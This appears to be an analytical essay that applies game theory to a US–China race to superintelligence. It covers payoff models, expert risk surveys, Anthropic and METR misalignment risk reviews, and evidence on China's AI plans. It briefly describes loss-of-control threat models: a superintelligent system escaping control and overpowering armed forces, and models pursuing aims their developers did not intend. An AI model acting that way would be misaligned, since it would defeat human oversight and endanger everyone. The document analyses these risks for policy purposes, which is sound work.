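The last step raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which produces a trust dilemma. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than one-third. The value is higher because the countries could work together, for example by agreeing on safety tests, sharing research on safety and on preventing misuse, and checking each other's compliance. It also reflects the possible benefits of deterrence, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a state should pursue deterrence, because it could lead to war.

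This step assumes much of what a government would want to know. Mutual restraint is worth 5 if the cooperation works, and a government that doubts it will work should use a lower figure. Deterrence is also hard to fit into this step, since a threat to sabotage a racing state mainly makes racing less attractive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a trust dilemma more directly. They count the dangers of racing only where both states race, but a state that races alone also takes less care and might provoke an attack. If they had also subtracted a point from the payoff for racing alone, it would have been 2 after the third step, less than the payoff for mutual restraint.

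### Do the reasons for racing lead to a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman argue that they do. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring dominance and that states put their own security first. They then argue that, on these assumptions, a race would create three dangers:

- *War between great powers.* A rival that feared for its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was ready, hoping to keep the war limited.
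- *Loss of control.* A system able to overcome the world's armed forces would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. It would probably also have to improve very quickly to outrun rival systems, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling it.
- *Concentration of power.* The few people in charge of the system would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign states. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that it was supposed to protect.

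To win a race to superintelligence, a state would have to avoid a war between great powers, keep control of the AI it built, and keep the race from undermining liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too.

The three dangers are good reasons to prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but states in a prisoner's dilemma have that preference too. In a trust dilemma, states must also prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think they will if the chance of disaster is more than negligible. This is right if dominance would make a state no safer than a secure balance already does. If dominance would make it even slightly safer, which option is better depends on the probabilities.

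The security-seeker, for example, values dominance only 5 points above balance. If racing alone carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 15, and the chance of dominance stayed at 60 per cent, racing alone would be worth 0.6 × 55 + 0.35 × 50 = 50.5. This is slightly more than mutual restraint is worth, and two security-seekers would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a country which builds superintelligence alone will win unless it loses control of the system. It concludes that the game is a trust dilemma when the chance of losing control is greater than W/(W + D), where W is how much better winning is than mutual restraint and D is how much worse catastrophe is than mutual restraint. This threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is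 99 times as bad. For the security-seeker it is 5/55, or about 9 per cent, and for the share-seeker it is 50 per cent.

This formula does not include the value of losing the race. Many advocates say the United States must race because Chinese dominance would be intolerable. That is a reason to race if China might be racing, and to demand strong evidence that it is not. It gives the United States no reason to race if China is holding back, unless Americans doubt that China's restraint would last.

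### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman expect a modest amount of trust to be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. They conclude that methods of checking compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough. However, their own examples imply very different amounts of trust.

In their payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. (The printed order of the payoffs, read in the usual way, would make holding back best whatever the rival did, so they presumably meant the reverse.) A state with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that its rival will too. But in their earlier example, the United States has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, so it should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that China will neither lose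 control of one nor gain dominance.

How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends partly on how bad it is to hold back alone. In the running example, if the security-seeker valued subordination at 0, the same as catastrophe, instead of 10, a mutual race would be worth 22 to it and holding back alone 12.5. Although the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race would widen from 24 points to 28, the security-seeker would need to be 68 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, up from 62.5.

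Verification is still easier in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, because it only has to show each side what the other is doing. But Katzke and Futerman explain that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. They think this would defeat a treaty covering all AI, because AI's military and civilian uses are so hard to separate. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which they expect to need the largest data centres and to be distinguishable from most civilian work. That distinction looks harder to draw now that companies use their general-purpose models to help build the next ones.

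As Mueller's warning implies, the danger of war does not depend on whether superintelligence could actually defeat nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win a war and go to war as a result. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, racing states would still run this risk but would have much less to gain.

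The risk of concentrated power is less likely to deter leaders from racing, because they might expect to hold that power themselves. Rendall and colleagues do not count this risk among their three main dangers, which are being overtaken, war and loss of control.

### When the rivals are different

Two rivals may also have different values. In the running example, a share-seeker always races, so a security-seeker facing one should race too. The share-seeker then gets 44 and the security-seeker gets 26, although the security-seeker would have been content with balance. A catastrophe-averse state always holds back, so a security-seeker facing one can safely do the same, and both get 50. A share-seeker facing a catastrophe-averse state races alone and gets 72.5, while the other state gets −26.5. A security-seeker's best reply therefore depends on its rival's values, which it has to judge from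 incomplete evidence.

Rivals can also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a leader and a laggard that can each race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. When the two are almost level, each is most tempted to cut corners, and both tend to race unless they greatly fear a catastrophe. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, which the paper calls "subversion". The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway. The laggard races because it fears a catastrophe less and the leader's pause gives it a small chance to overtake. The United States is ahead, so an American government considering a pause would have to worry about this outcome.

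In the same model, racing is more likely when both countries are sure that superintelligence is possible, because a strong leader expects to win and a laggard becomes desperate. Moderate doubt makes a pause more attractive to both, because there may be no race to win.

### Sabotage as an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in the dominant equilibrium each sabotages the other. Hendrycks and colleagues hope instead for a stand-off in which the threat of sabotage stops both countries from racing.

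Root then adds three complications: destabilising "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play could sustain restraint. Repetition can work either way because it lets countries punish cheating but may also let an early advantage grow from one round to the next.

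The prospects for cooperation improve only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. These could give both countries a reason to work together to prevent that spread. But a shared danger may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that competitors deploy AGI too early even when they count global ruin as a loss to themselves.

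## Does a greater danger of catastrophe deter racing?

In some formal models, as most people would expect, a state races less if it thinks a race is more likely to end in disaster or that the disaster would be worse. In another model, a worse disaster makes no difference to when a state acts, and in a variant of that model it makes the state act sooner. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about what will happen if a state holds back.

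### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that many later ones start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

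A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams, none of them knows how capable anyone is, and all choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI has to succeed before it matters whose it is. The team therefore gains ε*se*/μ by cutting the corner. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

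*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, and with μ and enmity *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If enmity is halved, both teams take full precautions. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Raising μ makes everyone safer, because the race then depends mostly on skill and a team gains little by being careless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

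The size of the disaster affects this model through *e*, even though a disaster is always worth 0. *e* is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. For the security-seeking state in the running example, these gaps are 45 and 55, so *e* is 0.82. Two such states, with μ at 1, would accept a 39 per cent chance of disaster. For the catastrophe-averse state, the gaps are 45 and 355, so *e* is 0.13, and two such states would take full precautions. A worse catastrophe therefore deters racing in this model, because a team that takes more care makes the world safer whenever it wins.

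### When the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two rivals are near the end of a race to AGI. Either can deploy its system now and become the leader, or wait and become the follower. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI that works safely.
- π is the probability that AGI deployed now is safe.
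- *D* is the cost of global ruin to each side.
- *I* is what the leader spends on deployment.
- *S* is the share of AGI's value that goes to the follower. Tan expects it to be close to 0.

The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the follower's is

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both, because ruin strikes both sides whoever causes it. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it and leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. Leading is therefore better than following once *V* is greater than

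*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

This is the trigger for deployment, and *D* has no effect on it. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

A state can also ask whether deploying is better than having no AGI at all, which is worth 0. For the leader, this is so only if *V* is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π).

This break-even value does rise with *D*. The table shows both thresholds when *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *S* is 0, along with the payoffs if AGI is worth 30.

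| Cost of ruin, *D* | Trigger | Break-even value | Leader's payoff if *V* is 30 | Follower's payoff if *V* is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −6 | −20 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | −186 | −200 |

Tan calls the range between the trigger and the break-even value the "suicide region". In this range, each side expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose more if the other deploys first. If ruin is made ten times as bad, the leader's advantage stays at 14 points and the region becomes much wider.

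Tan compares this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, whereas waiting in the AGI race offers no such protection. Refraining is therefore worth about 0, and a strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. With the same numbers, this threshold is 37.5 for the less destructive war and 262.5 for the more destructive one, so the greater danger does discourage an attack.

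The size of the disaster cancels out completely, but its probability still has some effect, because AGI that is likely to fail is worth less. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the trigger would rise from 12.5 to 20. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race. This holds if the warning shot only convinces governments that ruin would be worse than they had thought. If it convinced them that their own systems were likely to fail, they would have some reason to wait.

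Tan's remedies change what the two sides win or lose. If the follower were sure of 40 per cent of the gains, the trigger and the break-even value would both be 62.5 when *D* is 100, and the suicide region would disappear. To achieve this when *D* is 1,000, the share would have to be about 49 per cent. A regulator could also make the leader risk collateral worth twice *D*, though Tan accepts that nobody could post that much against global ruin. Both remedies are harder to apply to governments than to companies, because no authority could collect the collateral from a great power, and a state that had just gained dominance could refuse to share.

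### The saviour premium

So far, both sides are equally likely to deploy safely. Tan then considers a state that believes its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self, and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. With *S* at 0, the advantage of leading becomes

π_self × *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, the "saviour premium", is the harm that the state believes it would prevent by deploying before a more careless rival. Since *D* multiplies the difference in safety, a worse catastrophe now gives the state a stronger reason to hurry.

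The table shows the trigger for a state that thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, with *I* still at 10.

| Chance that the rival's AGI is safe | Trigger if *D* is 50 | Trigger if *D* is 100 | Trigger if *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.25 | 0 | Below 0 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 18.75 | 25 | 137.5 |

In the top row, a difference of ten percentage points is enough to remove the trigger when *D* is 100, so the state would deploy AGI that was worth nothing to it just to beat its rival. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. Governments can reason this way too.

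If one of two states is bound to deploy, the more careful state reduces the danger by deploying first. But both may believe they are the more careful one, and at least one must be wrong. Both will then deploy earlier than either would if they agreed about the risks.

The bottom row of the table shows how much Tan's main result depends on the assumption that a state's restraint gives its rival no extra time for safety research. The rival's AGI might be safer because the rival is more careful or because it deploys later, since the probability of safety in Tan's model rises with the time spent on research. If a state's restraint led its rival to spend longer on safety, raising π from 0.8 to 0.9, the size of the catastrophe would again affect the state's decision. With *D* at 1,000, AGI would have to be worth 137.5 before the state deployed, 11 times as much as when waiting gained no time.

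Tan compares leading and following at a single moment, so the follower gets no extra safety by waiting. This describes two states fairly well if both are ready to deploy and expect each other to do so at once, but poorly if they are still years away from deploying.

### When both states can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, models two states that each choose between racing and pausing to make their systems as safe as possible. For each state, a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a loss of control is worth −*C*. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. The winning state's system is safe with probability 0.85 if the state raced and is certain to be safe if it paused.

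Suppose the two states are equally capable and *W* is 1. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its odds improve by an amount that depends on another quantity, σ. When σ is 0.2, racing alone multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so the racing state has a 67.9 per cent chance of winning and the pausing state 32.1 per cent.

Against a rival that pauses, the choices are worth:

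- pausing: 0.5
- racing: 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

These are equal when *C* is about 0.76. Against a rival that races, they are worth:

- racing: 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.425 − 0.15*C*
- pausing: 0.321 − 0.679 × 0.15*C*, or 0.321 − 0.102*C*

These are equal when *C* is about 2.16. Each state should race if *C* is below 0.76 and pause if it is above 2.16, whatever the other does. Between those values, each should do what the other does, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

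Lowering σ to 0.1 raises both thresholds:

| σ | Chance of winning by racing alone | Racing is always best if *C* is below | Pausing is always best if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |

The prospect of a worse catastrophe therefore deters racing here, but the catastrophe may have to be very bad. When σ is 0.1, a state that expects its rival to race should pause only if losing control would be almost nine times as bad as winning would be good.

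A higher probability of catastrophe would make it easier for states to keep to a joint pause, but a state would need a greater fear of catastrophe to pause alone. In the model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster, which gives it a bigger advantage over a rival that pauses. If racing carried a 30 per cent risk instead of 15, with σ at 0.2, the lower threshold, for a joint pause, would fall from 0.76 to 0.29, while the upper threshold, for pausing alone, would rise from 2.16 to 3.06.

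### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" according to what the two states do. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. In *Preemption*, both race. In *Trust*, each copies the other. In *Subversion*, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races.

Their formulas also show how a lead changes the thresholds. The table keeps σ at 0.2 and *W* at 1, and measures the lead by the stronger state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

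| Stronger state's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never | Above 2.16 |
| 70% | *C* below 0.90 | Never | 0.90 to 1.46 | Above 1.46 |
| 90% | Never | Never | *C* below 2.17 | Above 2.17 |

A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning should pause even if it considers a loss of control no worse than defeat, because racing would add little to its chance of winning and a lot to the danger. Whether both states pause then depends on the weaker one. A joint pause is possible at a lower *C* when the lead is moderate than when it is very large, because a state that is almost certain to be defeated has less to lose by racing.

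In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how far luck, as opposed to capability and haste, decides who wins. Racing is less attractive when σ is high because it gives a smaller advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and explain its effect on racing that way, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it.

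Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would reduce the difference in value between racing and pausing without changing which was better. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, the state would end up in the same position whether it had raced or paused, apart from the money it had spent. A 50 per cent chance of impossibility would therefore halve the difference.

A "pause" in this model is also weaker than a moratorium, because one state goes on to win even if both pause. A joint pause is therefore worth only an even chance of victory or defeat. On a scale where dominance is 1 and subordination is 0, the security-seeker's values put *C* at 0.22, so in this model it always races. But it values balance at 0.89. If a joint pause led to balance, racing alone would be worth less, at about 0.55, and the security-seeker would pause whenever it trusted its rival to pause, as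 it does in the running example.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement depends on two assumptions, and the running example shows the effect of each. Let the value of catastrophe be −*K*, with the security-seeker's other values unchanged. If the rival races, racing is worth 26 − 0.2*K* and holding back is worth 18.5 − 0.15*K*. Increasing *K* reduces the value of racing more, because holding back lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15. The state should hold back if *K* is above 150.

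If holding back did not lower the danger, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 20 per cent, and the chance of balance would fall from 25 to 20 per cent. Holding back would be worth 16 − 0.2*K*, which is always 10 points less than racing. This is Tan's cancellation, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to change the decision. The shared harm in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues also drops out once the rival is racing, for the same reason. So the models differ partly on whether a state's own restraint lowers the total danger.

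The models also differ on whether both states can wait. In the running example, racing against a restrained rival is worth 45.5 − 0.15*K*, and joint restraint is worth 50, so a greater danger makes a joint agreement more valuable relative to racing. Tan's model excludes joint restraint because it assumes that the rival will accelerate. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, which describes the choice before a race begins. On this view, the fear of catastrophe can help to prevent a race but cannot stop one that is nearly over. That seems right, but it doesn't specify when a race is nearly over. Two states that can still slow down and check on each other have more options than Tan's model allows.

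Whether restraint lowers the total danger probably depends on which state holds back. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so a slower American pace would probably slow China too and give both countries more time for safety research. A slower Chinese pace would do less to slow the United States directly, though it might weaken the American argument for moving fast.

AI researchers have not always agreed that slower progress is safer. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that about 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in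 which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but they asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend.

### How large is the danger?

Grace and colleagues also had each researcher answer one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

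| Cause in the question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave a figure of at least 10 per cent. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

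These answers are weak evidence about the true probability. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet researchers asked about it alone gave higher figures than those asked about AI in general. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Only 15 per cent of the researchers they contacted took part, and expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster. Still, few people are in a better position to guess, and medians of 5 to 10 per cent are far too high to ignore.

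The research group AI Impacts ran a later round of the same survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the general question was 10 per cent, up from 5. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the mean was 18.3 per cent, and across all three questions about a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25 per cent. The survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and the researchers answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

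Individual experts' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The paper also found that many AI experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain part of the disagreement.

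Some recent estimates cover a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

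Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The figure for an AI arms race was 16.6 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and a great power could recover from that. A government should not use these figures for an outcome that it considers as bad as extinction.

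The evidence about existing systems is more direct. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that rating for METR (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and thought its report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Their check was fairly light because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

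That is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but not about a race to superintelligence. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as models improve unless safety methods improve too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

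A government needs to know how much its own racing would add to the danger from AI, and none of these figures estimates exactly that. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 survey in support of their 15 per cent risk from racing, and assume that a pause carries no risk. But the researchers surveyed were estimating the total danger from AI, including any that would remain if the government didn't race.

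In the running example, suppose the rival holds back, racing alone still brings a 60 per cent chance of dominance, and any extra chance of catastrophe comes out of the chance of balance. The security-seeker should then race if racing adds less than six percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and hold back if it adds more. For example, it should race if racing raises that chance from 5 per cent to 10, but hold back if racing raises it from 5 per cent to 15. Researchers who disagree by tens of percentage points about the total chance of catastrophe cannot settle whether racing adds closer to five points or ten.

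The other two states can decide with a much less precise estimate of how much racing adds to the danger. The share-seeker should race even if racing adds 30 points. For the catastrophe-averse state, an increase of less than one point is enough to rule out racing.

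## What should a state believe about its rival?

In the running example, a security-seeking state should hold back if it is more than 62.5 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. The state has to start with a guess about that probability and revise it as evidence comes in, using Bayes' rule to calculate by how much.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A 30 per cent chance that the rival is holding back means odds of 3 to 7. For each new piece of evidence, the state multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the rival is holding back, divided by its probability if the rival is racing. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

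Suppose the state starts at 30 per cent and then observes four things. The figures are invented.

| Observation | Probability if the rival holds back | Probability if it races | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its leaders call for shared control of AI | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Nobody can find a large state project to build AGI | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Its laboratories publish their best models | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
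| Many companies share its computing power | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |

The ratios multiply to 7.2, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into about 3.1 to 1, or a probability of 76 per cent. The state should now hold back. The official statements alone would have raised the probability only to 34 per cent, because a racing state has almost as much reason to make them.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent, and they may not be. A country short of advanced chips might have no giant project, publish its models to win users and leave its computing power scattered, whatever its government wanted. If the last three observations should have a combined ratio of 2 instead of 6, the probability is only 51 per cent and the state should race.

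If the rival could easily hide a project, failing to find one tells a state little about whether it exists. But a sudden drop in published research can be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

### How racing changes the rival's choice

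With Jeffrey's version of the expected-value rule, the state can also allow for its own influence on the rival. Let *h* be the probability that the rival holds back if the state does, and *r* the probability that it holds back if the state races. With the security-seeker's values, holding back is better when

*h* > (7.5 + 19.5*r*)/31.5.

If the state has no influence on its rival's choice, *h* and *r* are equal and the threshold is 0.625, as before. If racing would cut the chance of the rival's restraint to 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.42. If racing would certainly make the rival race too, it falls to 0.24, so the state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that its rival will also hold back.

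Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They are more confident that racing changes what a rival believes about its incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves, but the belief is enough to start a race.

American chip policy gives some evidence of how China reacts. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that two rounds of American export controls had pushed China's long-standing semiconductor programme "into high gear". Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of that market before 2023. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* notes that China also built its own satellite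 navigation system after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, and its own space station after American law shut it out of the international one.

In most of these cases China was reacting to being denied something, which is not quite the same as reacting to a rival's speed. The cases still make it hard to believe that *h* and *r* are equal.

This also affects how a government should interpret its intelligence. If the United States speeds up and then sees China speed up, it learns something about *r* but much less about *h*, which it needs to know if it is considering slowing down.

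### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concluded in 2025 that neither China's public rhetoric nor the public evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supports the claim that it is racing to build AGI. That September, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent or that current methods would be enough to reach it. They added that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target, that there was no sign of a Manhattan-style project, and that the government was mainly promoting the use of AI throughout the economy, under a programme called "AI+". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is among American companies.

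The spending figures are mostly consistent with this. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, according to Chan, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese state money narrows the gap somewhat. A New York Times report, summarised in enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, said state-guided funds invested more than $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, with hundreds of billions more pledged in 2025. But in January 2026, after earlier building had left data centres idle, Xi warned provincial governments against reckless spending (TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*), whereas a government desperate to be first would probably accept some waste.

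Computing power is harder to interpret. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives an official national total of 2,185 exaflops at the end of June (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). That total doesn't show how much any one laboratory could devote to a single model. CNA's *China's new five-year plan calls for AI throughout its economy, tech breakthroughs* reports that China promised "hyper-scale" computing clusters in the Five-Year Plan published in March, but these would be useful both for a race and for everyday services.

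The opposing view is that China is pursuing both AGI and wide adoption. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) traces the AGI goal from a national plan in 2017 to the AI+ programme. Beijing's city government helped found an institute for general AI in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

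Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Jamestown Foundation often treats support for large general-purpose models as support for AGI, and the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks it was safe to assume the second meaning in 2017 but no longer is. The new Five-Year Plan lists general-purpose models separately and says China will "explore pathways" towards AGI. Even so, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AGI is missing from the plan's executive summary, and Business Standard's *Beyond AI* notes that AI is one of several priorities, alongside quantum technology and fusion.

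Qian also warns against relying on official language, because Chinese laboratories may be doing what Americans would call recursive self-improvement without using the term. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code.

By November some companies were speaking more openly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Another article in The Wire China, written after the Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 models were released, calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic uses means China is not serious about AGI.

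Beijing's signals in 2026 were mixed. In September a senior official described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States (Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*). Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees calls to slow down as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance" (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*). On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. Four days later Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

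China's openness is also less certain to last than it was. The heads of Chinese laboratories said in July that they felt no official pressure to stop publishing models, but Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would be a weak warning sign, since a government might also impose them for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse.

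The evidence is fairly strong that China had no crash programme for AGI in 2025, and it still points that way in late 2026. But Chinese companies seem to be moving about as fast as their chips and money allow, and the government has refused to slow down while China is behind. There is little public evidence about whether China would accept limits if the United States did, which is what an American government most needs to know.

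China also has to judge the United States, and a Chinese analyst filling in the table above would reach a gloomier result. Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A few American companies own vast amounts of computing power and keep their best models closed. Even if China wanted only security, it would have good reason to doubt that the United States would show restraint.

### Two overestimated rivals

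The United States has twice raced against a rival that was much further behind than it feared. In 1939, scientists who had fled Europe worried that Germany, where chemists had just discovered nuclear fission, would build an atomic bomb first. The United States committed to a full-scale project in 1942, the same year that German officials decided against one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the project's emphasis on speed over safety partly to uncertainty about Germany. Calculations showed that the bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues kept worrying until the first test.

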